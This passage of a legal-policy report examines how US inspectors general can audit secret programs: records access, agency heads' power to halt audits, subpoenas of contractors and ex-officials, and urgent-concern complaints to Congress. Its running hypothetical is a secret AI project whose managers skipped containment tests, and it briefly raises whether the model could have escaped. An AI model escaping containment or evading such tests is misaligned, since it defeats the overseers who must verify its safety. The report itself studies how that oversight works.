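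In 2008, Congress ordered the IGs of the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the DNI's office to review the program comprehensively. Their joint *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* was published in July 2009. Its most serious finding was that the administration had relied on a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, for the first assessment of the program's legality, and that his colleagues had not reviewed his work in the usual way. The Justice Department's IG called this "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found factual flaws in Yoo's analysis.

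The IGs also found that the program had helped some counterterrorism investigations but had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work. Intelligence officials struggled to name specific successes that came directly from it.

The Justice Department's IG used grand jury material and other sensitive records when examining the program, and Brian saw no evidence that the office had ever handled such cases irresponsibly. That weakens the argument that IGs are too great a security risk for the most secret programs. Once IGs gained access, they produced a useful public account of one such program, but they were too late to correct the legal analysis when officials were first relying on it.

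The 2016 Act might not have made much difference. It strengthens an IG's position when an agency refuses a request for records, but the Justice Department's IG could hardly have requested records of a program he didn't know about.

### What an AI audit would need to see

The rest of this section analyzes the statute's wording and is not settled law. Congress wrote the list of "records, reports, audits" and so on in 1978, when most government files were on paper. An audit of a secret AI project would need some things that fit the list easily and others that don't.

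| What the auditor needs | What it would show | Does "records" clearly cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The data and computing power the project used, and who approved each training run | Yes |
| Test results | Which safety tests the staff ran and what happened | Yes |
| Logs of agent actions | What the AI did when it carried out tasks on its own | Yes, if the project kept them |
| A copy of the model | The stored numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves | Unclear, though "other materials" may cover it |
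| A chance to run the model | How the model behaves in new tests | No |

In the earlier example, the engineer's managers skipped two containment tests. An auditor could establish this from records alone, by comparing the dates of the training runs with those of the tests. But the records wouldn't show whether the model could have escaped. Someone would have to run the missing tests to find that out.

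An IG can review a project's logs only if the project creates and keeps them. Section 406 gives an IG access to material that the agency has, but doesn't require the agency to record anything. The 2024 SAP instruction requires officials to keep SAP records under the normal federal rules, but a project that treated its agent logs as temporary technical data might still delete them before an auditor asked for them.

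Whether the statute covers the model itself is open to argument. An agency's lawyer could point out that everything on the statutory list is a kind of document, and that courts often read a general phrase such as "other materials" in light of the words before it. The IG could reply that the model's weights are a stored computer file and that Congress meant "all" to be broad.

The IG's power to subpoena contractors is worded more broadly than the access clause, covering "data in any medium" and "any tangible thing" under the U.S. Code. The agency's lawyer might argue that Congress would have used the same words in the access clause if it had wanted the same reach. An IG could therefore have a clearer claim to a model on a contractor's computers than to the same model in a government laboratory.

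Running the model goes beyond looking at material the agency already has. An IG may request "assistance" from an agency, which must provide it "insofar as is practicable." The IG could use this power to ask the project's staff to run a test while auditors watched. The staff would control the setup, so the test would be weaker evidence than one the auditors ran themselves. The IG could hire outside experts to design a better test, but the project would have to read them in and give them time on its computers.

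## When may an agency head stop an audit?

The officials most likely to run a secret AI project can stop an inspector general's (IG) work on national-security grounds. This power varies by agency. The Secretary of Energy can only withhold certain information from the IG, while the Director of National Intelligence can stop a review of any subject. Congress must be notified each time an official uses the power, but the deadlines for notice vary widely.

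### Seven versions of the power

The oldest power to stop an inspector general's audit belongs to the Secretary of Defense and dates from 1982. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*.

| Official and statute | Subjects | Test | What the official may stop | Who tells Congress, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense (5 U.S.C. 408) | Intelligence and counterintelligence; sensitive operational plans; other Defense units' criminal investigations related to national security; other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | Necessary to preserve national security interests | Starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation; access to the information; subpoenas | The IG, within 30 days; the Secretary then has 30 more days to send reasons |
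| Secretary of the Treasury (5 U.S.C. 412) | Criminal investigations; undercover operations; confidential sources; policy decisions that could move markets; intelligence; serious threats to national security or to Secret Service protection | Necessary to prevent disclosure of the information or significant harm to national interests | Carrying out or completing an audit or investigation; access; subpoenas | The Secretary gives the IG written reasons, with no deadline; the IG forwards them within 30 days |
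| Attorney General (5 U.S.C. 413) | Civil and criminal investigations; undercover operations; confidential sources; intelligence; other serious threats to national security | Same as Treasury | Same as Treasury | Same as Treasury |
| Secretary of Homeland Security (5 U.S.C. 417) | Much the same as Justice, plus counterterrorism and Secret Service protection | Necessary to prevent disclosure, preserve national security or prevent significant harm to U.S. interests | Same as Treasury | The Secretary tells the IG within 7 days; the IG tells Congress within 30 days and states any disagreement |
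| Secretary of Energy (5 U.S.C. 421) | Restricted nuclear data; nuclear safeguards information; intelligence and counterintelligence | Necessary to protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | Access to the information only | The Secretary tells the IG within 7 days; the IG tells Congress within 30 days |
| CIA director (50 U.S.C. 3517) | Any subject | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | Starting, carrying out or completing an audit, inspection or investigation; subpoenas | The director, within 7 days |
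| DNI (50 U.S.C. 3033(f)) | Any subject | Same as the CIA | Starting, carrying out or completing an audit, inspection, investigation or review | The DNI, within 7 days |

The Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security IGs, like the DoD IG, work under the agency head's direct control whenever an audit requires information on a listed subject. The agency head can therefore stop such an audit or direct it, for example by narrowing its scope. Either step triggers the notice to Congress.

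The list of subjects would do little to protect an audit of a secret AI project. The Defense statute covers "intelligence matters" without defining them, and a model that sorts intercepted messages would easily fall under that term. If the model didn't, the Secretary could invoke the clause on other serious threats to national security.

Some of the tests for stopping an audit are easier to meet than others. The CIA director and the DNI must find a threat to "vital" interests. Under the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice*, the Attorney General need only find that stopping the IG is necessary to prevent disclosure of the kinds of information the provision lists. The Treasury Secretary has the same test under the U.S. Code. Every audit shows information to auditors, so an agency's lawyer could argue that almost any audit of intelligence work meets this test.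 The IG could answer that "disclosure" means release to people without approved access. None of the seven provisions gives the IG an appeal, so the agency head's reading would normally prevail unless Congress stepped in.

The Energy Secretary's power is the narrowest. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary can withhold protected information but cannot order the IG to drop an audit. If managers at a national laboratory skipped a containment test on an AI model, the IG could probably still examine the test schedule. A CIA-sponsored project at the same laboratory would be harder to audit because much of its material might count as intelligence.

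Older copies of these laws omit the power to deny access to information. The Government Accountability Office's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists powers to stop audits, investigations and subpoenas, but no power to withhold a file. The amendment history suggests that the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 added this power, though the Act otherwise strengthened IGs' right to records. An agency head can now let an audit continue but withhold the most important records. Withholding them still requires notice to Congress, but it looks less drastic than canceling the audit and could have much the same effect.

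### Why Congress accepted the power

The 1982 law that created the DoD IG appears to be a compromise. The Secretary gained control over audits involving war plans and intelligence, where a leak could get people killed. In return, Congress got an IG who was largely independent in ordinary work, such as checking contracts, and who had to report any use of the Secretary's control. The department would probably have resisted a law without that control much more strongly.

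The Defense version gave other agencies with secrets a precedent to cite. Congress gave the Treasury a similar power in 1988 and adapted the list of subjects to the department's work, which is why it includes decisions that could move markets. Congress wrote other versions for the CIA, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and later the DNI. GAO found that by 2009 the Postal Service's Board of Governors and the chair of the Federal Reserve also had the power.

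The U.S. Code's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security* contains two safeguards that the Defense statute lacks. It requires the IG to tell Congress whether he or she agrees with the Secretary's decision to stop an audit, and it provides that a prohibition should not limit Congress's own right to information.

### If the DNI stopped an audit of an AI program

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example works on an AI project in the DNI's office and tells the IC IG that managers skipped two containment tests. Under the U.S. Code, events might unfold like this:

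- **March 1, 2027:** The IC IG opens an audit and asks for the test records.
- **March 15:** The DNI stops the audit after deciding that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests.
- **March 22:** The DNI's deadline for sending a classified statement of reasons to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The DNI must tell the IC IG about the statement at the same time and provide a copy, as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allows.
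- **After March 22:** The IC IG may send the committees comments on the statement. The law sets no deadline for them.

The committees would learn that the DNI had stopped an audit and why. They might not learn whether the tests took place, because the auditors had only two weeks and may never have seen the records. The first account would come from the official who runs the project. The IC IG could correct that account in comments to the committees, but might have to work from a redacted copy of it.

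The prohibition would not expire, and the committees could not overturn it by a vote. They could question the DNI, demand the records or try to cut the project's funding. The law does not require the DNI to tell any other committee or the public. The prohibition would bind only the IC IG, so if the DoD IG had jurisdiction over part of the project, that office could continue its own work unless the Secretary of Defense stopped it too.

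Congress might wait much longer for an explanation if the project belonged to the Defense Department. If the Secretary prohibited an audit on March 15, the DoD IG would have until April 14 to notify the committees, and the Secretary could then take until May 14 to give reasons. A six-week training run that began on March 16 would have finished by then. The DoD IG could shorten the wait by notifying Congress on the first day, but the Secretary would still have 30 days from that notice to explain the decision.

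### The one use that GAO found

In March 2009, a former Homeland Security IG told a House subcommittee that the Treasury Secretary could block an IG's investigation. The subcommittee's chair, Representative Diane Watson, asked GAO how often agency heads had used such powers. GAO contacted the IG offices at the seven agencies whose heads had them at the time. Six offices reported no use, and the Justice Department's IG reported one.

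That case grew out of 1996 articles in the *San Jose Mercury News* alleging that government employees had ignored or protected California drug dealers with ties to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels in the Iran-Contra affair. According to DOJ OIG's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), the Justice Department's IG, Michael Bromwich, investigated for 15 months and signed a 407-page report on December 17, 1997. He planned to publish it the next day.

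One of the dealers in the articles, Oscar Danilo Blandon, had become a government informant after his arrest in 1992. Bromwich found no ties between Blandon and the CIA, and concluded that Blandon had received a short sentence because he helped with other cases. But the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun using him as an informant again in September 1997. To protect his cover, Blandon had told his targets that he had cooperated against only one dealer, and Bromwich's report showed that he had helped the government against many.

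The DEA and federal prosecutors argued that publication would endanger Blandon and their investigation. Bromwich replied that much of the information was already public and that holding back the report would feed suspicions of a cover-up. Attorney General Janet Reno sided with the DEA and formally invoked the prohibition power on January 23, 1998. Bromwich notified Congress the same day. After the drug investigation ended, Reno lifted the order, and Bromwich published the report unchanged on July 22, about seven months late.

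Reno used the power fairly carefully. Reno (1998) said in *Statement of Attorney General Reno* that she had acted to protect a law enforcement operation and had promised from the start to release the report unchanged. Bromwich agreed that the department had not been trying to suppress his findings, but he criticized the decision to reactivate Blandon without properly consulting his office, which had been close to finishing its investigation.

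The dates are less reassuring, because even in this case an informal delay came before the formal letter. Reno's statement places her decision in December, but she did not sign the letter until January 23. By then, the report was 36 days past its planned publication date, and officials had spent that time arguing about it. The duty to notify Congress began only when she formally used the power.

GAO's count stops in 2009 and depends on what the IG offices reported. More recent evidence also suggests that formal use is rare. Mark Greenblatt, a former Interior Department IG who once chaired CIGIE, said that in his experience no agency had ever invoked the power, according to a news report that Senator Duckworth's office (2026) republished. The 1998 case shows that it has been used at least once. The public might not know of a later use at the CIA or the DNI's office, because the statement to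 Congress can be classified.

### The Homeland Security dispute

The Department of Homeland Security kept records from its IG in 2025 and 2026 without formally using the power to prohibit an audit. On March 2, 2026, the IG, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on one of those committees, attached the letter to his inquiry. The document, Peters (2026), lists 11 cases in which the department had denied or withdrawn access. Cuffari added that no secretary or acting secretary had ever sent him a written notice invoking the power.

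Several of the cases concerned access to databases. In November 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement cut off the IG's access to a database his office had used for about ten years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database but refused them direct access, so they could not check the extracts against the full data. An auditor of an AI project would have the same problem if managers handed over only a selection of the test logs.

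In a more serious case, Cuffari's office asked in April 2025 for access to a counterintelligence database for a criminal investigation with national security implications. The department promised access in July if the DNI authorized it. Cuffari's office obtained that authorization on September 5, but the department's intelligence office still refused. Cuffari had rejected conditions proposed by the department, because they would have revealed details of the investigation to people who might have been connected to the allegations.

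The intelligence office also blocked the IG's access to compartmented programs. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, Cuffari was reviewing how the Secret Service handled intelligence about threats to the people it protects. Another intelligence agency approved him for a compartmented program that held relevant information. Homeland Security's intelligence office had only to read him in, which Cuffari called a "purely ministerial step," but it had refused since September 2025. It also refused to read in his investigators for a second program. An official could stop an audit of a secret AI project in the same way, without issuing a prohibition.

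Cuffari complained to Secretary Kristi Noem in December 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied in January that the IG would have to justify his requests under a framework of "six distinct variables." Cuffari objected that the framework had no basis in the Inspector General Act and denied Percival's claim that he wanted unlimited, real-time access to all the department's systems.

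The department did raise the possibility of formally using this power. Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote that Percival had reminded the IG's staff of section 417, the department's version of it. Noem then asked for a list of all the IG's pending work, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to end any of it. Percival said that neither he nor Noem was trying to halt an investigation. The Blaze's *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law* quotes a department spokeswoman, who argued that a secretary was entitled to use a law Congress had passed and that Congress could change it.

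She was right that the power exists, but section 417 covers audits and investigations that need particular kinds of sensitive information. Its text does not mention a right to a list of everything the inspector general is doing, and such a list could warn officials that they were under investigation.

The dispute soon extended to what Cuffari could tell Congress. According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*, Percival warned that reporting the access problems to Congress could amount to "bad faith." At a hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, confronted Noem over allegations that the department had barred Cuffari from discussing a classified report on airport checkpoints with certain committees. The report covered secret tests that followed the TSA's decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Trump fired Noem within days of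 the hearing.

In April, Senator Mark Warner asked her successor, Markwayne Mullin, not to obstruct the IG, according to Falls Church News-Press' *Warner Demands DHS Accountability* (2026). In June, Mullin told a House committee that he knew of some IG investigations but was not sure what they were about, as Federal News Network's *Mullin testifies on DHS contract reviews, CISA staffing* (2026) reported. His testimony suggests he didn't have the kind of list Noem had requested, but it doesn't show whether the IG got his database access back.

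A formal refusal would at least have brought the dispute to Congress sooner. If Noem had invoked section 417 when Inspector General Cuffari asked for the counterintelligence database, Congress should have received her reasons and his response within 37 days. Cuffari's letter came almost 11 months after he asked.

### Why formal use is rare

Agency heads may use the power rarely because they are restrained. To use it formally, a senior official must sign an order and defend it to Congress, which discourages trivial objections. The 1998 case fits this explanation, since Reno acted to protect a particular informant and lifted the order when the danger passed.

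Agency heads may not need to use their power to stop audits if IGs avoid audits they expect the agency to stop. Greenblatt (2026), in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats*, called the department's behavior "a shot across the bow" to the independence of IGs. The threat did not silence Cuffari, the DHS IG. He complained to Congress, and his office publicly announced reviews of immigration enforcement. But he may be an unusual case. An IG who quietly drops an idea for an audit leaves little evidence, so researchers can't tell from the record how often this happens.

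The evidence for informal delay is much stronger than the evidence for formal prohibition. Cuffari reported 11 denials and no formal prohibitions. Similarly, during the FBI's long refusal to give the Justice Department's IG certain records, the department relied on other confidentiality laws even though the Attorney General had the power to prohibit audits.

Informal obstruction also occurs under both parties. In 2024, two Republican lawmakers accused Homeland Security under Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, a Democratic appointee, of delaying or restricting the IG's access in four major cases, according to The Blaze's *DHS obstruction could hamper Trump shooting investigations lawmakers warn*. It also happens at agencies whose heads lack the power to stop an audit. The Education Department is not on GAO's list, but its acting IG, René Rocque, told Congress in May 2025 that the department had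 spent six weeks denying and delaying access to documents and staff. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quotes her letter.

Rare formal use of this power is therefore poor evidence that agencies leave their IGs alone. The CIA IG's reporting requirements are a better test because they can reveal a delay even when the director has never issued an order. Under the U.S. Code, the IG's six-month report must include a certification that the IG has had full and direct access to all relevant information. If the IG cannot obtain important documents after trying every alternative, the IG must immediately tell the intelligence committees.

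### Should an agency head have this power?

There are good reasons for some version of the power. Even an honest auditor can endanger an operation, because each additional person with access increases the chance of a leak, and interviews may reveal the operation to people who shouldn't know about it. The agency head is responsible for the safety of the people involved and may know about risks that the IG doesn't.

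A formal power to stop an audit also produces a record of who stopped it and why. Without that power, officials with a real secret to protect would have more reason to stall. Cuffari used the existence of the power to support his own case, arguing that the department had no legal basis for refusing him because Noem had not invoked section 417 or cited another law that limited his access.

But the power lets an official stop an audit of his or her own decisions. In the AI example, the DNI could give the same order to protect a secret technique or to hide that the project skipped its safety tests. Duckworth made a similar objection to section 417, which she said let a secretary choose a pretext regardless of the true motive.

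When a CIA employee reports an urgent concern to Congress through the IG, the law lets a director with a conflict of interest return the complaint to the IG, who then sends it to the DNI. The director's power to prohibit audits and investigations has no similar procedure. A director could therefore stop an investigation into his or her own conduct, but would have to give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

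Secrecy is also a better reason for some restrictions than for others. Reno needed only to delay publication, and she did so after Bromwich had finished his investigation and interviewed the informant himself. A secret AI project might have equally good reasons to stop auditors from copying a model or publishing its methods. It would be much harder to justify stopping auditors who had already been read in from checking whether the staff had run the required tests.

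## What can an inspector general compel from contractors and former officials?

Most IGs can order a private company to hand over documents, but very few can order anyone outside the government to answer questions. This would matter in a secret AI project, because private companies would probably do much of the work, and people who knew about a bad decision might have left by the time an IG started asking.

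### Documents and testimony

An administrative subpoena is an order that an agency issues on its own authority, without first asking a judge. It can demand testimony, documents or both, as the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2006) explains. An IG could use a document subpoena to get an AI project's test logs, which might show that a containment test never took place. A testimonial subpoena could make a manager explain who decided to skip the test and why, even if nobody wrote the reason down.

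Most IGs can subpoena documents but not testimony. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code covers records, electronic data and physical objects that an IG needs for the job. It also lists "answers," but a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that IGs had no general power to subpoena testimony. An IG can put a willing witness under oath but can't use section 406 to force anyone to appear.

Even so, the power to compel documents is broad. The Department of Justice told Congress that the Inspector General Act was the most significant source of administrative subpoena power in the executive branch. In 1987, an appeals court allowed an IG to use a subpoena even if the IG was only collecting records for a Justice Department investigation.

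The DoD IG is the main exception for secret programs. Since 2009, it has been able to subpoena testimony from anyone except federal employees, under section 408 of the U.S. Code. It must notify the Attorney General seven days before issuing the subpoena.

The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) found only two other offices with a similar power. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs who oversee emergency spending, had this power without specific limits. The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had to give the Attorney General ten days' notice of a subpoena and drop it if the Attorney General objected that it would interfere with an investigation. The law set the VA IG's power to expire on May 31, 2025.

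The IC IG and the CIA IG can subpoena only documents. Congress amended the IC IG's statute several times between 2012 and 2024, but the U.S. Code lists no change to this limit. Neither IG may issue a subpoena on behalf of an agency it oversees, so the CIA, for example, can't use its IG to collect a company's records for the agency's own purposes.

| Inspector general | Company records | Company's current staff | Someone who has left |
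|---|---|---|---|
| DoD IG | Subpoena | Testimonial subpoena | Testimonial subpoena |
| IC IG | Subpoena | Right of access if the company works for an intelligence agency | Voluntary interview |
| CIA IG | Subpoena | Right of access if the company works for the CIA | Voluntary interview |
| Energy Department IG | Subpoena | No testimonial subpoena; depends on the contract or the person's consent | Voluntary interview |

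### What happens when someone refuses

An IG can't fine or jail a person who ignores a subpoena. Suppose the DoD IG wants to question a former manager at an AI company about skipped tests, and the manager refuses. The case would go roughly like this:

1. The IG notifies the Attorney General, waits seven days and issues the subpoena. The Secretary of Defense could stop it at this point on national-security grounds.
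2. The manager refuses to appear, and the IG refers the case to the Justice Department, whose lawyers normally represent agencies in court.
3. The Justice Department asks a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The judge generally considers whether the IG has authority over the subject, whether the evidence is relevant and whether the demand is too burdensome.
4. The judge orders the manager to testify. If the manager still refuses, the judge can hold them in contempt of court, which can mean a fine or jail.

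A company that refuses to hand over documents faces much the same process, though the IG doesn't have to give the Attorney General seven days' notice. The statutes set no deadline for the Justice Department or the court. The IG has little leverage if the Attorney General doesn't want to bring the case, and the president might not want the Attorney General to bring one over a secret project.

Under the Fifth Amendment, a court order also can't make the manager give self-incriminating answers, although prosecutors can sometimes get the testimony by granting immunity.

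### Why it matters whether someone has resigned

An IG can question a serving federal employee without a subpoena, because employees must cooperate and the agency can discipline or fire those who don't. Employees can still refuse to incriminate themselves, but the agency can usually require answers if it first assures them that prosecutors won't use those answers against them.

The agency loses most of this leverage when the employee resigns. It can't fire a former official, and the official may have a new employer who would rather they said nothing. The Congressional Research Service says employees who leave to frustrate an investigation are a particular problem for supporters of stronger oversight.

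The IC IG and the CIA IG have a legal right to question contractors' staff. If someone refuses, the U.S. Code lets the CIA's director end the contract or have that person removed from their job, and the DNI has similar powers. But an agency that relied on one company's AI model might be reluctant to cancel its contract over a refused interview.

### Fox's three cases

The IC IG, Christopher Fox, described how these limits affect his work in written testimony for a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee on June 24, 2026. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, gave three examples:

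- **An employee who bought illegal gun parts.** In February 2023, Fox's office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company. Investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute. The employee kept their job and clearance during that time, and customs officers found the illegal items only after detaining the employee on a trip to Israel.
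- **A contractor who searched security files.** In June 2021, a contractor looked through the security profiles of 159 people without authorization. The files included details of their foreign contacts, which could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. The IC IG's office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, and removing the contractor took another 15 months.
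- **A former senior official who influenced contracts.** In March 2021, the office opened an investigation into a former official who had gone to work for a large intelligence contractor. He or she had contacted serving employees to influence the award of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Investigators couldn't compel testimony and had trouble arranging an interview through the Justice Department. They first interviewed the former official in December 2024, more than three years after opening the case. By June 2026, a civil settlement was close.

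Fox blamed much of the delay on his office's lack of criminal investigators. He said FBI agents were often unfamiliar with intelligence compartments and unacknowledged programs, while his own staff lacked the training to build cases that prosecutors could take to court. As a result, his office often handled criminal conduct only as an administrative matter. He asked Congress for the law-enforcement authority that 25 other IGs have.

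The cases are good evidence that Fox's investigations are slow, but he chose them to support a request for more power, and the delays don't all have the same cause. In the gun case, the office was waiting for a decision on prosecution, which the Justice Department would still make if Fox had his own criminal investigators, though they might have gathered evidence sooner and helped prosecutors decide faster. In the second case, it took 15 months after the first interview to remove the contractor, so a stronger power to question people wouldn't obviously have shortened the delay.

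The third case is the clearest argument for a testimonial subpoena. But the U.S. Code already gives the IC IG a right of access to the employees of any intelligence agency's contractor, and the former official had joined one. Fox doesn't say in his account whether his office tried to use this right. If it did, the threat of losing a job or contract was apparently not enough to get a prompt interview.

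### What law-enforcement authority would add

Fox supported the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, which Representative Rick Crawford and Senator Chuck Grassley, both Republicans, introduced on June 9, 2026. He told the committee that the bill would give him investigators who could "preserve evidence, compel testimony, and properly investigate crime and misconduct."

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026) applies section 406(f) of title 5 to the IC IG's office. That subsection lets the Attorney General authorize an IG's investigators to carry guns, make arrests, and seek and execute search and arrest warrants. The bill doesn't contain a power to compel testimony. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026) has the same substance.

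A search warrant would help if a contractor's employee were about to delete files, because investigators could seize the computer instead of waiting for a response to a subpoena. But a judge would first have to find probable cause that a crime had taken place. Skipping an AI safety test might break a project's rules without breaking any criminal law, in which case the new authority would add little.

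Investigators also could not use an arrest to make someone talk. A grand jury can compel testimony, but prosecutors control it. Better criminal investigators might persuade prosecutors to use one more often, which may be part of what Fox had in mind.

The Attorney General would also keep a lot of control over the IC IG's law-enforcement authority. The Attorney General would write the guidelines and could suspend the authority if the office broke them, and no court could review that decision. The bill would, however, exempt the IC IG from the initial test in the U.S. Code, as the law already does for the 25 other offices. Under that test, an office normally gets law-enforcement authority only if the Attorney General finds that it is significantly hampered without it, that other agencies can't give enough help, and that the office has adequate safeguards.

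Crawford and Grassley argue that the authority would help the IC IG bring cases prosecutors can use. The House Intelligence Committee says in *Crawford, Grassley Act to Provide IC Inspector General with Critical Law Enforcement* (2026) that the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75% of the cases the IC IG refers to it, and that the difficulty of building classified cases is a significant reason. The committee doesn't give the rate for other IGs for comparison. Prosecutors may also decline cases because the evidence is weak or the offense is minor.

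### Objections, and what happened to the bills

Some members of Congress worry that IGs could abuse a power to compel testimony. An IG could use it to pressure people who have done nothing wrong or to question witnesses about matters outside the agency's business. A badly timed interview could also warn a suspect or disrupt a criminal case, so most proposals require notice to the Attorney General.

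The risk is greater in leak investigations. In March 2019, the IC IG at the time, Michael Atkinson, and the Justice Department's IG met a presidential advisory board to discuss testimonial subpoenas for "non-agency individuals" as a way to reduce unauthorized disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Administrative Subpoenas for Leak Investigations* (2019). A journalist who received classified information would be a non-agency individual, so an IG with this power might try to make the journalist name a source. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the power to contractors and former employees.

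An earlier bill, H.R. 4917, took roughly that approach. It covered contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, according to *House Report 115-799*. A panel of three other IGs would have reviewed each subpoena before it went out, and the IG would then have notified the Attorney General. These checks would make abuse less likely, but for a compartmented program, the government might first have to give the three reviewers access to it.

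Congress did not enact that general power. The House later passed a similar one in H.R. 2662, the Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act, but negotiators left it out when they put other parts of that bill into the defense authorization law for 2023. The VA's IG got the power in June 2022 and had issued two testimonial subpoenas by the end of September. This suggests that an IG can use it sparingly, but the evidence is limited to four months at one department.

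The proposal for law-enforcement authority has gone further. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) had already called the lack of criminal investigative authority a critical gap and said Fox's office was working with the DNI and Congress on it. By July 20, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) had approved an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 that included the authority. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) also reported the provision. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported a separate bill, S. 4615, on August 5, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Committee approval does not change the law, so the House provision gave Fox no new powers.

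### An AI company under a classified contract

Suppose an AI company trains a model for a secret project in the DNI's office, and the IC IG hears that managers skipped two containment tests. The IC IG could subpoena the company's contract records, test results, training logs and internal messages about the tests. The IG would also have a good argument for obtaining a copy of the model, because the subpoena power is worded broadly.

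The IG would have to show that the material was necessary for overseeing the DNI's programs. That should be easy for records of tests the contract required. The company could object to a demand for records on its commercial products or on research it did before the contract. But if the company had used earlier safety tests to win the contract, the IG could argue that the records of those tests were relevant because they would show whether it had told the government the truth.

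The IC IG could also question the company's current staff, including engineers without clearances, because the statute covers any employee of an intelligence contractor.

Several useful things would depend on the contract:

- **Logs:** The contract could specify which records of the model's actions the company must keep, and for how long.
- **New tests:** The contract could give auditors computing time and help from the company's engineers, so that they could run the model themselves.
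- **Suppliers:** A cloud company might hold some of the logs. The IG could subpoena them, but interviews with the cloud company's staff would be easier if its agreement with the AI company required them to cooperate.
- **People who leave:** The contract could require the company to ask engineers to agree in advance to interviews after they leave. Such an agreement might help, but enforcing it against an unwilling witness could mean another lawsuit.

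Fox also wants IGs to have explicit power to inspect all intelligence systems, with no exception for "novel technologies." That power could help an IG examine an AI model directly, but the Parity Act doesn't include it.

Suppose the engineer who ran the containment tests has resigned and joined a company with no government contracts. The IC IG could invite the engineer to an interview and ask who canceled the tests, what reasons the managers gave and whether anyone changed the records afterward. The engineer could decline, but knowingly making a material false statement to a federal investigator is a crime even in a voluntary interview.

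If the engineer refused, the IC IG could still subpoena any relevant notes or messages the engineer had kept, and could question former colleagues who still worked for the contractor. If the engineer later took a job with another intelligence contractor, the IC IG's right of access would apply again.

The DoD IG could subpoena the engineer's testimony if the project belonged to the Defense Department, which could include an NSA project. If the project belonged only to the DNI's office or the CIA, the DoD IG would probably have no jurisdiction, and the government's choice of where to put the project would have determined whether any IG could make the engineer testify.

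## How does a warning reach Congress through an inspector general?

An inspector general (IG) can send Congress a seven-day letter about a serious problem the office has found. An intelligence employee or contractor can also start a warning by bringing an urgent concern to the IG. Both routes have short deadlines but normally run through the head of the agency. In 2025 and 2026, a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence took more than eight months to reach senior members of Congress.

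### The seven-day letter

Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, the IC IG sends its version of the seven-day letter to the DNI, who must forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees and may add comments. If the problem involves part of another department, the committees that oversee that department must also receive the relevant portion of the letter. A letter about an AI model that the DNI's office built with a Defense Department unit should therefore also reach the armed services committees.

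Only the IG can decide to write the letter, so an engineer who reports skipped safety tests can't force the IG to send one. The statute requires a letter for "serious or flagrant" problems but doesn't define the phrase.

The IC IG must notify the intelligence committees directly and immediately if an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official, or if the IG and the DNI can't resolve a dispute that affects the office's work. This requirement would help if the DNI had personally approved skipping the tests, although the DNI could still prohibit the investigation.

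### The urgent-concern procedure

Congress created the urgent-concern procedure in 1998. Any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors may take a complaint to the IC IG. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* also lets staff at the NSA and three other Defense intelligence agencies go to the DoD IG, and FBI staff go to the Justice Department's IG. A complaint to the IC IG goes through these steps:

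| Step | Deadline | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| The employee submits a written complaint and confirms that they intend to tell Congress | None | The person's employer may not count as part of the intelligence community |
| The IG decides whether the complaint is an urgent concern and appears credible | 14 days after the employee confirms that intent | The IG may decide it isn't urgent, or may not get the evidence in time |
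| The DNI forwards a credible complaint to the intelligence committees | 7 days after receiving it | The DNI may refuse, and no court can review the refusal |
| If the IG doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee notifies the DNI, through the IG, that they will contact the committees directly | None | The employee may give up |
| The DNI explains how to contact the committees securely | None | The DNI may not answer |

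The IG must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee may also tell the committees that a complaint exists and when it was made, but not what it contains.

Two weeks is a short time to check a complaint about a compartmented program. The Intelligence Community Inspector General told Congress in 2026 that the office lacked its own technical access to most records outside the DNI's office, and often had to get them through units close to the people under investigation, or even led by them.

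The office received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to the DNI or Congress. The IG found three not urgent, two came from ineligible people, one was withdrawn, and one remained open. One of the three non-urgent complaints was essentially an employment grievance, so this record doesn't show that the office suppressed valid complaints. But another of the three alleged abuse of authority, and the IG received more evidence about it after the 14 days had passed.

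The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) takes the place of another intelligence agency's head who has a conflict of interest over a complaint, but the U.S. Code provides no substitute when the DNI has the conflict.

### The 2019 complaint about the Ukraine call

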